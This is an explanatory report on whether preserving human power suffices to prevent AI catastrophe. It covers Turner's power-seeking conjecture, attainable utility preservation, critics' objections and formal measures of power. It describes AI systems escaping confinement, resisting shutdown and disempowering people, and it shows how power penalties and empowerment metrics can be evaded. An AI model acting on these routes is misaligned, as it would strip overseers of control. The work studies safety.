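# Whether preserving human power is enough to rule out AI catastrophe

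## What does it mean to say that preserving human power prevents AI catastrophe?

In AI safety, a power-preserving AI is a system guaranteed not to reduce what people can do, according to a stated measure and relative to a stated baseline. Suppose a system is instructed only to make paperclips and has no information about what people value. If it were capable enough, its best plan might be to turn mines, power stations and eventually farmland over to paperclip production. If its designers found a way to stop it from taking away anyone's ability to farm, travel, organize or switch it off, it would still make paperclips and have no information about human values. Whether that restriction alone would make it safe is an open question.

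The sufficiency claim is that an AI that leaves human power intact will not cause a catastrophe. Most of its appeal comes from a conjecture about why AI would be dangerous. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) argues that AI systems with the wrong goals would be dangerous mainly because they would take power from people in pursuing those goals. If that is right, stopping an AI from taking power removes most of the danger, and nobody has to write down human values first.

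### Goals, attainable utility and power

Turner's argument uses terms from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world. For the paperclip system, that number might be the count of paperclips. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward. The discount rate sets how much later rewards count toward that total. At a rate of one half, a reward next turn counts half as much as a reward now. At a rate close to one, rewards in the distant future count nearly as much as rewards now.

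Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation. A single event can raise it for some agents and lower it for others. If the sea floods a forest, for example, surviving there becomes harder for deer and easier for fish. Attainable utility also depends on the goal. A settler in a valley with rich ore and foul water has good prospects as a trader but will struggle to find safe drinking water. News can change an agent's plans without changing its attainable utility. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, an earlier post in the same series, Turner discusses a taxi driver who doesn't care where he drives. When the passenger names an address, the driver's plans for the next half hour change completely, but he can get what he wants exactly as well as before, so on Turner's account the news has no impact on him.

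Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, rather than one particular goal. Money gives people power because it helps with most plans, though banknotes would be useless to someone with nobody to trade with. Losing a limb reduces a person's power, and death takes away almost all of it. Researchers have proposed several formulas for power, and the differences between them matter later, but this informal definition is enough to follow the conjecture.

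A toy example shows why gaining or keeping power helps with so many different goals. An agent can eat a piece of candy now, which ends the game, or it can wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. An observer does not know which of the three endings has the highest reward for the agent and considers each equally likely to be the best. If only the ending matters, waiting is optimal for two out of three possible goals, because two of the three endings require it. This is true even if waiting itself has no reward. The same reasoning applies to being switched off, because shutdown is only one of a great many endings and is therefore the best one for few goals.

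Steve Omohundro made an informal version of this argument in 2008, suggesting that goal-directed AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves largely regardless of their goals. Turner and his co-authors later formalized the idea in theorems about simplified environments.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Turner defines a catastrophe for an agent as an event that destroys that agent's ability to get what it wants. This differs from the everyday meaning because it depends on the agent and on what the agent can still achieve. Grave harm, meaning severe and lasting damage in the ordinary moral sense, could in principle occur without a catastrophe of this kind.

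Turner calls a catastrophe objective when it destroys the abilities of many agents with many different goals. His example is an asteroid striking the Earth. Humans, AI systems and even trout have decent prospects of surviving or of looking at blue things before the impact, but not after it. The loss counts even if the agents don't exist, since smashing an empty fish tank destroys the possibility of a fish living in it.

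Other catastrophes are specific to particular values. Turner imagines a race of robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If every pebble on their planet turned to obsidian, the robots would lose everything they value, but a human visitor wouldn't care. He also imagines an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Any event is therefore a catastrophe for some conceivable goal. Turner argues that defining catastrophe in terms of what agents want is still useful, because human wants are not like this and most of the catastrophes people have reason to fear are objective ones.

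One of Turner's test cases is hard to place in either kind. Suppose an event traumatizes people so badly that they can no longer get what they want, while trout and machines carry on as before. Turner classes this as a loss of power, even though it looks like a value-specific catastrophe. His reason is that the traumatized people would be worse at achieving all sorts of goals, including staying alive and building red cubes. By this reasoning, any disabling damage to human minds counts as a loss of power. The same reasoning does not obviously cover an influence that leaves people just as capable but changes what they want.

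The definition also does not rank catastrophes by how bad they are. A reader of the post pointed out that an asteroid strike and an AI designed to torment people both qualify, although the AI is far worse. If such an AI were about to be released, a sensible person might even release a paperclip-maximizing AI to stop it, accepting a certain catastrophe to avoid a likely but worse one. Turner agreed with the reader.

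### The conjecture, phrase by phrase

The conjecture reads: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

A goal is unaligned if an AI pursuing it as well as possible would not do what people want. In Turner's technical version, a reward function is aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal and stays optimal as future rewards gain weight. Whether a goal is aligned depends on its effect on people, not on what the system is trying to do. Some unaligned goals are therefore harmless. For example, a reward function whose only optimal policy is to sit idle is unaligned, because people wanted something from the machine, but it hurts nobody.

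Turner's claim is about "optimal policies", meaning the best possible ways to pursue a goal. He restricts it to agents acting in the real world or in a comparably complex setting that contains other agents. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe is not a counterexample, because none of its moves can affect anyone's control over the future.

"Tend to" allows for exceptions, but the argument depends on "because of". Turner claims that when a catastrophic policy is the best one for some goal, it is usually because power helps achieve that goal. He points to the standard stories of AI disaster, in which a machine escapes its confinement, refuses to be shut down, or covers the planet in paperclips. In each story, the machine becomes better able to achieve its goal, and people are in the way.

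The argument also has to show that people lose power when an AI gains it. For this step, Turner uses the example of two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their reward functions are written the same way, but they still compete, just as two agents each rewarded for drinking coffee will compete for the coffee. Most goals Ogre might have require resources that Giant is using to protect its own position, so Ogre gains by dethroning Giant. Few agents are pure power-seekers, but Turner thinks the same competition arises among other agents because most goals require resources.

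He also tells the story from the loser's side. A stranger seizes a settlement, fortifies it and hires guards to keep the founder out. The land is as fertile as before, but the founder's prospects now depend on getting the stranger's permission to farm it.

### Two claims underneath

Turner derives the conjecture from a pair of claims:

- As long as people still control the future, their long-term attainable utility remains reasonably high.
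- Realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals.

The sufficiency claim depends on the statement about control, because that statement connects general ability to the particular things people want. Power measures average ability across many goals, but humanity has roughly one set of values. A world could keep many possibilities open while closing the few that people care about, and Turner has to show that this is unlikely.

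A well-known opposing argument is that human values are complicated and fragile. If a specification included nearly everything people value but left out boredom, a powerful AI following it might fill the universe with a single excellent experience, replayed forever. Turner accepts that a specification can fail in this way. But he argues that if people are still in charge of their own affairs and have energy, resources, time and competence, they can use these to make things good, and can avoid boredom without a written specification of it.

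Turner gives several reasons for thinking human prospects are sturdy in this way. Much of what people value is roughly additive over time and space, so a bad event in one place does not stop them from improving another. They also have many sources of value, and losing one leaves the rest. Finally, people care more about how the universe is than about its exact history, so their preferences do not contain arbitrary tripwires, such as someone tying a shoe. If they did, learning that some particular thing had happened, anywhere in the past, would partly ruin the universe for them for good, which Turner finds unrealistic. This last reason is the most contestable, since many people do think of certain past atrocities as a permanent stain, and extreme suffering may work the same way.

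Turner also observes that in most small model environments of the kind he studies, most reward functions offer several ways of accumulating reward, so a single event rarely wipes out all the value on offer. This is only modest evidence about human values, which are not a random sample of possible reward functions. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Turner's post, suggested a more direct connection between human values and power. Psychologists count autonomy, competence and good relationships among the basic human needs, and each can be read as a way of increasing what a person can achieve. If people partly value keeping their options open, their values may be less brittle than the fragility argument implies. Turner thought it plausible that evolution had selected some human values because they increase what people can achieve.

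The post also reproduces an older argument about the very long run. If no disaster prevents the eventual settlement of space, humans' share of the universe's resources will be close to their share of power when settlement begins. On that view, keeping the balance of power in humanity's favor is most of the alignment problem. The argument assumes that people who hold the resources will use them well enough, which is the same claim about control on a larger scale.

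The claim is still imprecise, because "reasonably high" is compatible with large losses short of destruction, and Turner does not say how large those losses could be.

Turner is more confident about motives. He thinks an AI harms people because they hold something it can use or because they might interfere. The theorems support part of this by showing that optimal policies for most reward functions seek power in a broad class of environments. Turner acknowledges that the original results assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the theorems do not prove that one agent's power-seeking is bad for the others around it. To fill that last gap, he has to rely on the story of Ogre and Giant, which is an informal argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged how far such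 theorems, including Turner's, can support fears of human disempowerment.

### The exceptions Turner grants

Turner lists cases that the conjecture does not cover, the clearest being "evil" goals. If a reward function directly rewards harm to people, its optimal policy is catastrophic because harm is the objective, and power is only a means of doing more of it. Turner sets such goals aside as unrealistic, which is why his claim about motives includes the word "realistically". This assumption seems fair for goals that designers choose by mistake, but less so if somebody might choose an evil goal on purpose.

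Accidents are another exception. An AI that mismanages a power grid could trigger a nuclear war without gaining anything from it. Turner does not deny that this would be a catastrophe, but his claim is about why catastrophic policies turn out to be optimal for an AI's goal, and this blunder would not be optimal. Real systems make mistakes, so the distinction is little reassurance that a given machine is safe.

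Turner also leaves out structural risk, the danger that AI systems deployed by many parties will together cause harm even if no single system is at fault. The conjecture is about one capable AI acting on the world. Turner calls the wider problem important but outside his scope.

The conjecture is that when somebody gets the goal of a single, highly capable AI system wrong, power-seeking is the usual route from that goal to catastrophe. It is not a claim that every AI disaster involves a grab for power.

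### Why the idea attracts

A safety measure based on power is attractive because it would not depend on knowing what people want. Turner imagines giving an AI commands such as "make paperclips" or "paint the car pink," each with the added instruction not to gain power. The designers would implement this instruction by reducing the AI's reward for the task in proportion to the power it gains. He calls the general approach attainable utility preservation. With this penalty, an AI told to make paperclips should have no reason to build many factories or copy itself. He expects it to find some narrow improvement in production and stop there.

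The penalty makes gaining power a trade-off for the AI rather than banning it. One reader asked whether an AI assigned to invent a better solar cell could read a materials science textbook, given that knowledge is power. Turner answered that it depends on how much power the AI would gain from reading it compared with other plans. The designers would start with a harsh penalty and gradually relax it until the AI does something useful. This is safe if catastrophic plans require far more power than reasonable ones, because the useful plans then become worthwhile well before the catastrophic ones. In Turner's illustration, catastrophic plans require ten times as much power.

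Earlier proposals for limiting an AI's impact tried to limit physical change. Designers had to decide which changes mattered and which distant consequences the AI was responsible for. For example, scrambling a group of stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change but would hardly matter to anyone. A penalty on the AI's own power avoids many of these decisions because the AI only has to estimate its own abilities.

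This safeguard limits the AI's power and does not measure human power. To protect people, it relies on the claim that an AI with nothing to gain from taking control has no reason to take it. A power-preserving AI, as defined at the outset, is guaranteed to let people keep their power. Both ideas assume that people who keep their power will be all right, but otherwise they need different evidence.

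In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner explained why limiting changes in an AI's abilities might protect human interests that nobody has specified. In one of his experiments, an agent can reach its target quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where it can never retrieve it, or it can take a slightly longer route around the box. When the designers penalize the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals, it takes the longer route, even though nobody told it that the box mattered. The hope is that an agent that stays able to do many things will also, incidentally, stay able to do the right thing once somebody works out what that is. If people can still correct the machine, and it can still do what they would have wanted, their losses are limited. Turner conceded that the reasoning is imperfect, because a robot's abilities are only a rough proxy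 for a person's. He used them partly because nobody knew how to write down the full range of actions a person can take.

Turner acknowledged from the start that the penalty hampers well-meaning systems as much as dangerous ones, so an AI under it could not, for example, police the world against other AI systems. By the time of the AXRP interview, he had also become less hopeful about the larger ambition. He described impact as a knob that competing firms would each be tempted to turn up a little further, even if engineers had built it correctly. With enough firms acting independently, he argued, one of them would turn it too far. He added that the approach does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designers were training for.

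He continued to work on the idea in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he investigated whether people could build capable AI with limited impact and no drive for power "absent a full solution" to alignment. He reported cautious, option-preserving behavior in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules generate elaborate patterns. These experiments showed that an agent can do its task under the penalty, but they involved no people and no agent capable of taking control from anyone.

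### How confident Turner was, and what he later took back

By May 2020 Turner had published a 70% credence that the conjecture is true and an 85% credence that, if it is true, the idealized penalty on power gain prevents catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and the penalty works, though Turner doesn't give this figure himself. The penalty might also work if the conjecture is false, so his numbers imply a somewhat higher overall chance of success.

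These are one researcher's stated beliefs at the end of a long project, and they apply to a concept. The 85% assumes that engineers implement it exactly as intended. Turner put the chance that there is a simple formula that avoids catastrophe at only 25%. The numbers also don't apply directly to the claim that preserving human power is enough, because the safeguard he was rating restrains the AI's power and doesn't measure anyone else's.

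Turner later added a warning to the conjecture post. The post treats reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, which he now calls a misconception that can seriously damage a reader's understanding of how AI works. He argues that reward in training acts more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the system. It shapes the AI's internal workings, but the resulting system need not try to obtain reward. He was harsher about the companion post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In a May 2023 note at the top of that post, he called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment," and pointed readers to follow-up work that moved away from optimal policies.

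The retraction weakens the claim about motives more than the claim about control. If trained systems do not pursue their reward functions, then facts about the optimal policies for those functions are poor evidence about which systems will seek power, and the claim about motives loses much of its formal support. The claim about control, that people who keep their power also keep good long-term prospects, depends on human values and the world, not on how AI training works. Turner's reasons for believing it are therefore as strong or as weak as they were in 2020.

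## Does safety follow from the conjecture?

The conjecture explains why AI systems with unaligned goals would cause catastrophes. The sufficiency claim is a prediction about AI systems that leave human power intact, whatever their goals. An explanation can be right without supporting a prediction of this kind, and it is easy to run together three different statements:

- The conjecture as worded: unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives.
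- The conditional reading: if the optimal policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.
- The sufficiency claim: if an AI leaves human power intact, it causes no catastrophe.

The conjecture as worded is partly a claim about how common dangerous goals are. The conditional reading doesn't depend on how common they are, so it could be true even if only one unaligned goal in a million led to catastrophe. Unlike the sufficiency claim, which is about the power people keep, both are about what AI systems seek.

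### Oxygen on the moon

Joe Collman pointed out a gap in a comment on Turner's original post (published under the username TurnTrout). He compared the conjecture to a claim of the same form, that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That claim is true, but it doesn't follow that people who arrived with oxygen would tend to live. They would still be in a near vacuum without water or shelter, and would soon die of something else.

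Collman thought Turner meant the conditional reading and suggested making it the official wording. He worried that readers would accept the weaker version, then unknowingly rely on conclusions that follow only from the stronger one.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that of 1,000 unaligned goals, 900 have optimal policies that cause catastrophe by gaining power, 50 have optimal policies that cause it in some other way, and 50 are harmless. The conjecture as worded describes these goals well, since power-seeking accounts for about 95% of the catastrophic ones. But 100 of the goals involve no power-seeking, and half of those are catastrophic. Learning that an AI doesn't seek power would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe only from 95% to 50%.

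### The argument by contrapositive

Turner argues from the conjecture to safety. In a later exchange of comments, he reasoned roughly that because catastrophe implies power-seeking, there is no catastrophe without power-seeking. He added that this was the structure of the argument and not an absolute rule. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, presented the same argument in a newsletter summary of Turner's series. In his version, an AI penalized for changing its own power has no incentive to seek power, so by the contrapositive of the conjecture its optimal policy will not be catastrophic. Shah called the case for the conjecture intuitive but not ironclad.

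"If A, then B" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A". This equivalence holds for strict conditionals but not for tendencies, as the made-up count shows. The argument therefore works only if the conjecture is a conditional that holds without exception.

For safety to follow, the conditional must also hold for an AI that is already under the safeguard. Lack of oxygen might explain every death among people who arrived on the moon without equipment, but people who brought oxygen tanks could still die of something else. Turner's standard disaster stories, such as the machine that escapes its confinement or refuses to be shut down, all involve an AI that is free to seek power. They are some evidence about why unrestrained systems would be dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what a restrained system would do. Turner made a related point about the formulas he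 had tried. If designers select hard for plans that gain no power on a formal measure, they may well get plans that gain an advantage the measure misses.

### Restraining the AI and protecting people

Even if the argument by contrapositive succeeds, it shows only that an AI that doesn't seek power is safe. The sufficiency claim is about a different safeguard, that the AI doesn't take power from people.

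Turner's attainable utility preservation restrains the AI by penalizing it for gaining power. In the conceptual version, "power" has its intuitive meaning, not one defined by a particular formula. Turner illustrated the idea with different ways of making paperclips. One AI makes ten a day. Another makes the same number but has taken over the planet and controls unused factories that could produce millions. The penalty is meant to distinguish between the two.

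Turner described the idea as pursuing a goal without becoming more able to pursue it, and Shah doubted that this was clear. Turner had imagined telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threatening to fire him if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, force the workers to stay longer, find better steel, or spread propaganda that led other people to hand over paperclips. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and left the answers for later, but he still thought the distinction was real.

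The penalty depends only on the AI's abilities, so it protects people indirectly. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that an AI's ability to get what it wants is a poor stand-in for people's ability to get what they want. Shah explained that limiting the AI might protect people if, as long as its power stays low, everyone else can pursue their goals about as well as they could without the AI. He thought keeping an AI's power low would probably work. But he didn't believe that the formula Turner was then proposing, which penalized the AI for becoming better at its own goal, would keep its power low unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing.

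Turner argues for the connection partly on the grounds that people who still have power over an AI can shut it off if they don't like what it begins to do. A smart enough system might then avoid even minor damage, such as breaking vases, to stay out of trouble. Krakovna answered with a case in which an AI gains no power and people lose nearly all of theirs. An AI designing new viruses in a synthetic biology laboratory carelessly lets one escape. The resulting pandemic kills most or all life on Earth, and shutting off the AI after the escape would not contain the virus. The pandemic does nothing to help the AI design viruses, so Turner's formula would not penalize the AI for causing it, but would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task.

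An AI can also gain power without people losing any. Andrew Sauer, another commenter on the conjecture post, suggested that Turner's "catastrophe" really means taking control away from humans, which would happen even if a friendly AI took over. Turner disagreed, because a powerful agent that helps people get what they want doesn't destroy their ability to get it. Such an AI would exceed any strict limit on AI power, but people might be able to achieve more than ever. They would be a little like the founder who can farm only with the stranger's permission, except that the permission is reliable. Knowing that it is reliable would require evidence about the AI's goals, which a safeguard based on power was supposed to make unnecessary.

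### Objections that affect only the conjecture

Krakovna's virus is also an objection to the conjecture itself. Turner divides catastrophic policies into those whose goal directly rewards the catastrophe and those that lead to it through power-seeking. In a footnote to his 70% credence in the conjecture, he acknowledged that Krakovna had given intuitions against this division. One was that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world. Since the world is fragile, a highly capable AI could trigger one fairly easily. The escaped virus fits neither of Turner's categories, because the AI's goal rewards new viruses rather than deaths, and the deaths don't give it power.

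Turner could answer that the escape is an accident, and that the conjecture doesn't cover accidents because they aren't part of an optimal policy. That answer works if the AI would have done better by containing the virus. But containment takes time and equipment, so an AI whose only goal is to design viruses may do best by skipping it. However, a pandemic that killed the people who run the laboratory and the power grid would probably end the AI's work too. A farsighted AI would then either prevent the escape or first make sure it could continue without people, which is a form of power-seeking. Krakovna's objection is therefore strongest for an AI that has a short task and whose goal doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

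An AI guaranteed to preserve human power could not release the virus, whatever its reasons, because a pandemic that kills most people destroys most human power. The sufficiency claim has an advantage over the conjecture because it does not depend on the AI's motives. However, engineers would have to predict effects on people, which Turner's penalty lets them avoid.

Recent philosophical doubts about instrumental convergence also do not affect the sufficiency claim. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power is useful for many goals and that many agents will therefore seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that power can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a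 bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI could also be only slightly misaligned. If it placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea, its goal would be undesirable, but that alone is no reason to expect it to disempower humanity.

The earlier paper by Thorstad cites a supporting result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. With few assumptions about how people design AI systems, convergence holds only for a few aims: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. These arguments weaken the conjecture because it claims that unaligned goals *tend* to lead to catastrophe through power-seeking. They don't affect the sufficiency claim, which is about what happens if people keep their power. That claim could be true or false even if no AI ever sought power.

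### What the AI is still free to do

Charlie Steiner, also commenting on Turner's post, raised a worry that matters more for guaranteeing safety. He argued that a powerful AI pursuing some goal while avoiding objective catastrophes, which destroy the abilities of many different agents, would still have an incentive to dethrone humans. In effect, it would do roughly the worst thing for people that wasn't also a catastrophe for everyone else. Turner replied that he wasn't suggesting an AI should directly aim to avoid objective catastrophes. He said the concept was useful for thinking about the problem, and that his next post, on attainable utility preservation, would address Steiner's worry.

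This is a fair answer on behalf of Turner's proposal, but a power-preserving AI is closer to what Steiner had in mind. It pursues its goal as well as it can while meeting a condition about what others can do. If the condition covers human power specifically, and measures it well, the AI can't disempower people. It still has a reason to sacrifice anything the condition leaves unprotected. Suppose that clean rivers contribute very little to measured human power and that a cheaper way of making paperclips pollutes them. The AI would choose the cheaper method because nothing in its instructions counts against polluting rivers.

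### Two meanings of catastrophe

Whether this kind of damage could be a catastrophe depends on how we define the word, but the claim that preserving human power is enough to rule out catastrophe has a problem under either definition.

In Turner's sense, a catastrophe destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. The sufficiency claim is then almost true by definition, because an AI that leaves people's abilities intact hasn't destroyed them. It falls short because power covers a wide range of goals and people have particular ones. Krakovna gave an example from SafeLife, a test environment based on the Game of Life. If she cares only about green patterns, and an agent destroys all of them when nobody can create new ones, it is "cold comfort" that the agent wasn't seeking power. Someone who cared about other patterns might have lost nothing. Turner replied that the conjecture isn't relevant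 to SafeLife, because the agent there has no other agents to gain power over. Designers could fix the mismatch by measuring people's ability to achieve their actual goals, but they would have to know those goals.

With that fix, the claim would be secure but nearly empty, because it would rule out grave harm only when the harm also reduces people's abilities. Turner's definition leaves out other harms too. A commenter imagined a health assistant whose objective is best satisfied when its user is dead, because dead people can't get sick. Killing the user would not give the AI any power. Turner agreed that an AI might do bad things like this, but replied that they weren't catastrophes under his definition because they weren't an existential threat. A guarantee that protected each person's power would forbid the killing. But anyone who hears that an AI "causes no catastrophe" could easily think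 that Turner's definition already rules it out.

If catastrophe instead means grave harm, the sufficiency claim would be very important, but it would need Turner's premise that people who still control the future keep reasonably good long-term prospects. It would also need some reason to think that people who are able to make things go well will do so. Attainable utility is how well people *could* do, but grave harm depends on what actually happens to them. A patient with the right medicine on the shelf can recover, but may die anyway if nobody knows what is in the bottle.

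### Having power and using it well

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of philosophical essays, gives reasons to doubt that safety follows from the conjecture. MacAskill distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if people survive. Protecting human power is mostly a way of surviving. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects the future, if people do survive, to be less than 10% as good as the best one they could feasibly reach.

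He compares the two problems by assuming an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future with 10% of the best feasible value. Removing every threat to survival would add a 20% chance of such a future, a gain of 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add the missing 90% of value in the 80% of cases where people survive, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. These numbers are rough personal estimates, but if they are anywhere near right, most of the potential loss would occur with human power intact.

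In an essay written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew is more likely to reach the island if it is big and close, or if they navigate well. The series argues that the target is small and that people are unlikely to home in on it. Keeping human power intact is like having a seaworthy ship, which the crew needs but which doesn't help them find the island.

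Falling short of a near-best future is not a grave harm in itself. MacAskill stresses that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still be far worse than the best possible one, and hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. Moral catastrophes are more of a problem for the sufficiency claim. Moorhouse and MacAskill include them among their reasons for thinking that a near-best future is fragile, citing both those already under way and those that future societies could easily fall into. MacAskill adds that failures to flourish are often much subtler than near-term catastrophes. A society can be rich, capable and free to choose and still do terrible things, such as keeping slaves, that most of its powerful members don't see as terrible.

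The sufficiency claim covers only harm that an AI causes, so mistakes that people would have made anyway don't refute it. But an AI could make such a mistake much worse, for instance by carrying out a cruel policy cheaply and on a large scale, without reducing the power of the people who chose the policy.

The best reply on Turner's behalf is that people who keep their power can correct their mistakes. Citizens can campaign against a bad law and governments can repeal it, but neither is possible after a permanent loss of control. MacAskill also wants to keep options open. He thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes. Such a society would plausibly have very low existential risk,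 many moral viewpoints, many possible futures still open to it and a thoughtful way of making major decisions. A power-preserving AI would help keep those futures open, but it wouldn't make anyone's decisions more thoughtful.

Correction also depends on people noticing a mistake and wanting to fix it, and an AI that changed what they value could make them stop wanting to fix it even though they still could. Some harms can't be corrected. If a country tortures prisoners for a century and then stops, stopping does nothing for the prisoners who have already died. Preserved power gives people the chance to end a harm once they recognize it, but it doesn't limit how severe the harm is before then or how long they take to recognize it.

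## How is human power measured, and what would a proof of its preservation show?

So far this report has used "power" informally, to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. That definition is too loose for a proof that a machine preserves human power. Such a proof needs a formula that turns a person's situation into a number, and a rule about how that number may change. A person's power can fall under one available formula but not under another, so a proof that uses one formula may guarantee nothing under another.

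### Average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure power by averaging attainable utility over many goals. They call their formula POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and γ is the discount rate, a number between zero and one. R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and R(s) is the reward it assigns to the present state. V(s, γ) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s by following the best policy for R. E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its present state. The fraction in front keeps the result finite, since total reward grows without limit as γ approaches one.

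Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With three states the average is 3/4, and with four it is 4/5. On this scale an agent with no choice scores 1/2 rather than zero, and each extra option adds less than the one before.

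POWER depends heavily on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in the distribution rewards only being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER. Turner's group handles this by proving that states with more options have at least as much POWER under most distributions of a given kind. That is enough for a theory of what agents tend to do, but an engineer who wants to protect actual people would have to choose one distribution and justify that choice.

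The formula also assumes perfect play. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, so the formula counts the jackpot as within the player's power, even though the player can't know which ticket will win. They therefore offer a variant that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. To show how it works, they describe an agent with an astronomical number of actions and five possible endings, two of which can each be reached by only one action. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. In the same environment, it scores 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easier endings, and 5/6 if it ever learns the whole layout.

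### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that contains no goals at all. Empowerment is the information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states:

Empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, or its sequence of actions over several steps, and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, meaning how many bits an observer learns about the later state from being told the action. The term p(a) is a probability distribution over actions, and the formula uses the distribution that maximizes the mutual information. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, and use it to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. In a world without randomness, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states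 the agent can reach, so eight reachable states give three bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the measure covers only how the agent could affect the world.

Measuring empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and the choice can matter a great deal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges. They also describe two environments with equal empowerment, even though only one lets the agent choose an early outcome and a later one independently. They concede that a version of empowerment defined over whole histories, rather than single later states, might fix both problems.

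The lack of goals is harder to fix. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use the version of empowerment defined over whole histories and still find a case where a person has more of it when they can reach none of their goals than when they can reach any of them. The person has four possible goals and three turns, and an assistant decides what the person's controls are connected to. It can connect them to a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals and block every route to the goals. On each turn the person can then flip one switch or none, which makes eight options per turn and 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the assistant can freeze the board and open the routes, so that the person attains whichever goal they pursue, but this allows only 13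 distinguishable histories, or about 3.7 bits.

An AI that replaced the working controls with the switchboard would therefore raise the person's empowerment by more than 5 bits while making all of their goals unattainable. With more switches or more turns, the gap grows without limit. A proof that an AI never reduces empowerment would not rule this out.

### Counting attainable goals

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham put goals back into the measure without requiring the AI to know which ones people have. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a goal is a set of states of the world that somebody might want, such as all the states in which the house is warm. For each goal g they define a capability C(s, g). It equals 1 if the goal already holds in state s. Otherwise it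 equals γ times the average capability in the next state, or 0 if the process has ended without the goal being reached. The result is the discounted probability that the person would reach g if they were pursuing it. Individual power combines these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal in a chosen set, not only the goals the person actually has, so the measure is goal-agnostic. The exponent ζ is greater than one. The result is in bits of power, and a person who is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits.

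The formula follows from seven axioms, together with the requirement that every state belong to at least one goal:

- Only the capabilities matter, and not which goal each of them belongs to.
- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it has no effect on which of them offers more power.
- Adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
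- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations offers more power.
- If a person's life divides into two independent parts, the power in each part adds up to the total.

The top four axioms require power to be calculated from a sum with a separate term for each goal. Reliability, the preference for concentrating capability in fewer goals, makes each term grow faster than the capability, and the axiom about delay then makes the term proportional to the capability raised to an exponent above one. Additivity requires taking the logarithm of the sum. For example, somebody who can choose among four meals and, independently, among eight destinations has 32 combined goals, which gives 5 bits of power: 2 from the meals and 3 from the destinations.

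The axioms don't fully determine the measure. Those for capability leave its exact form open, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest form for pragmatic reasons. They argue from symmetry that the exponent, ζ, should be 2. If a person picks freely among k outcomes, the person is all-powerful and chance has no influence, so the measure should be log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k outcomes with equal probability, whatever the person does, the measure should be −log₂ k, which requires ζ to be 2. This is a reasonable convention, but no fact about human life requires it.

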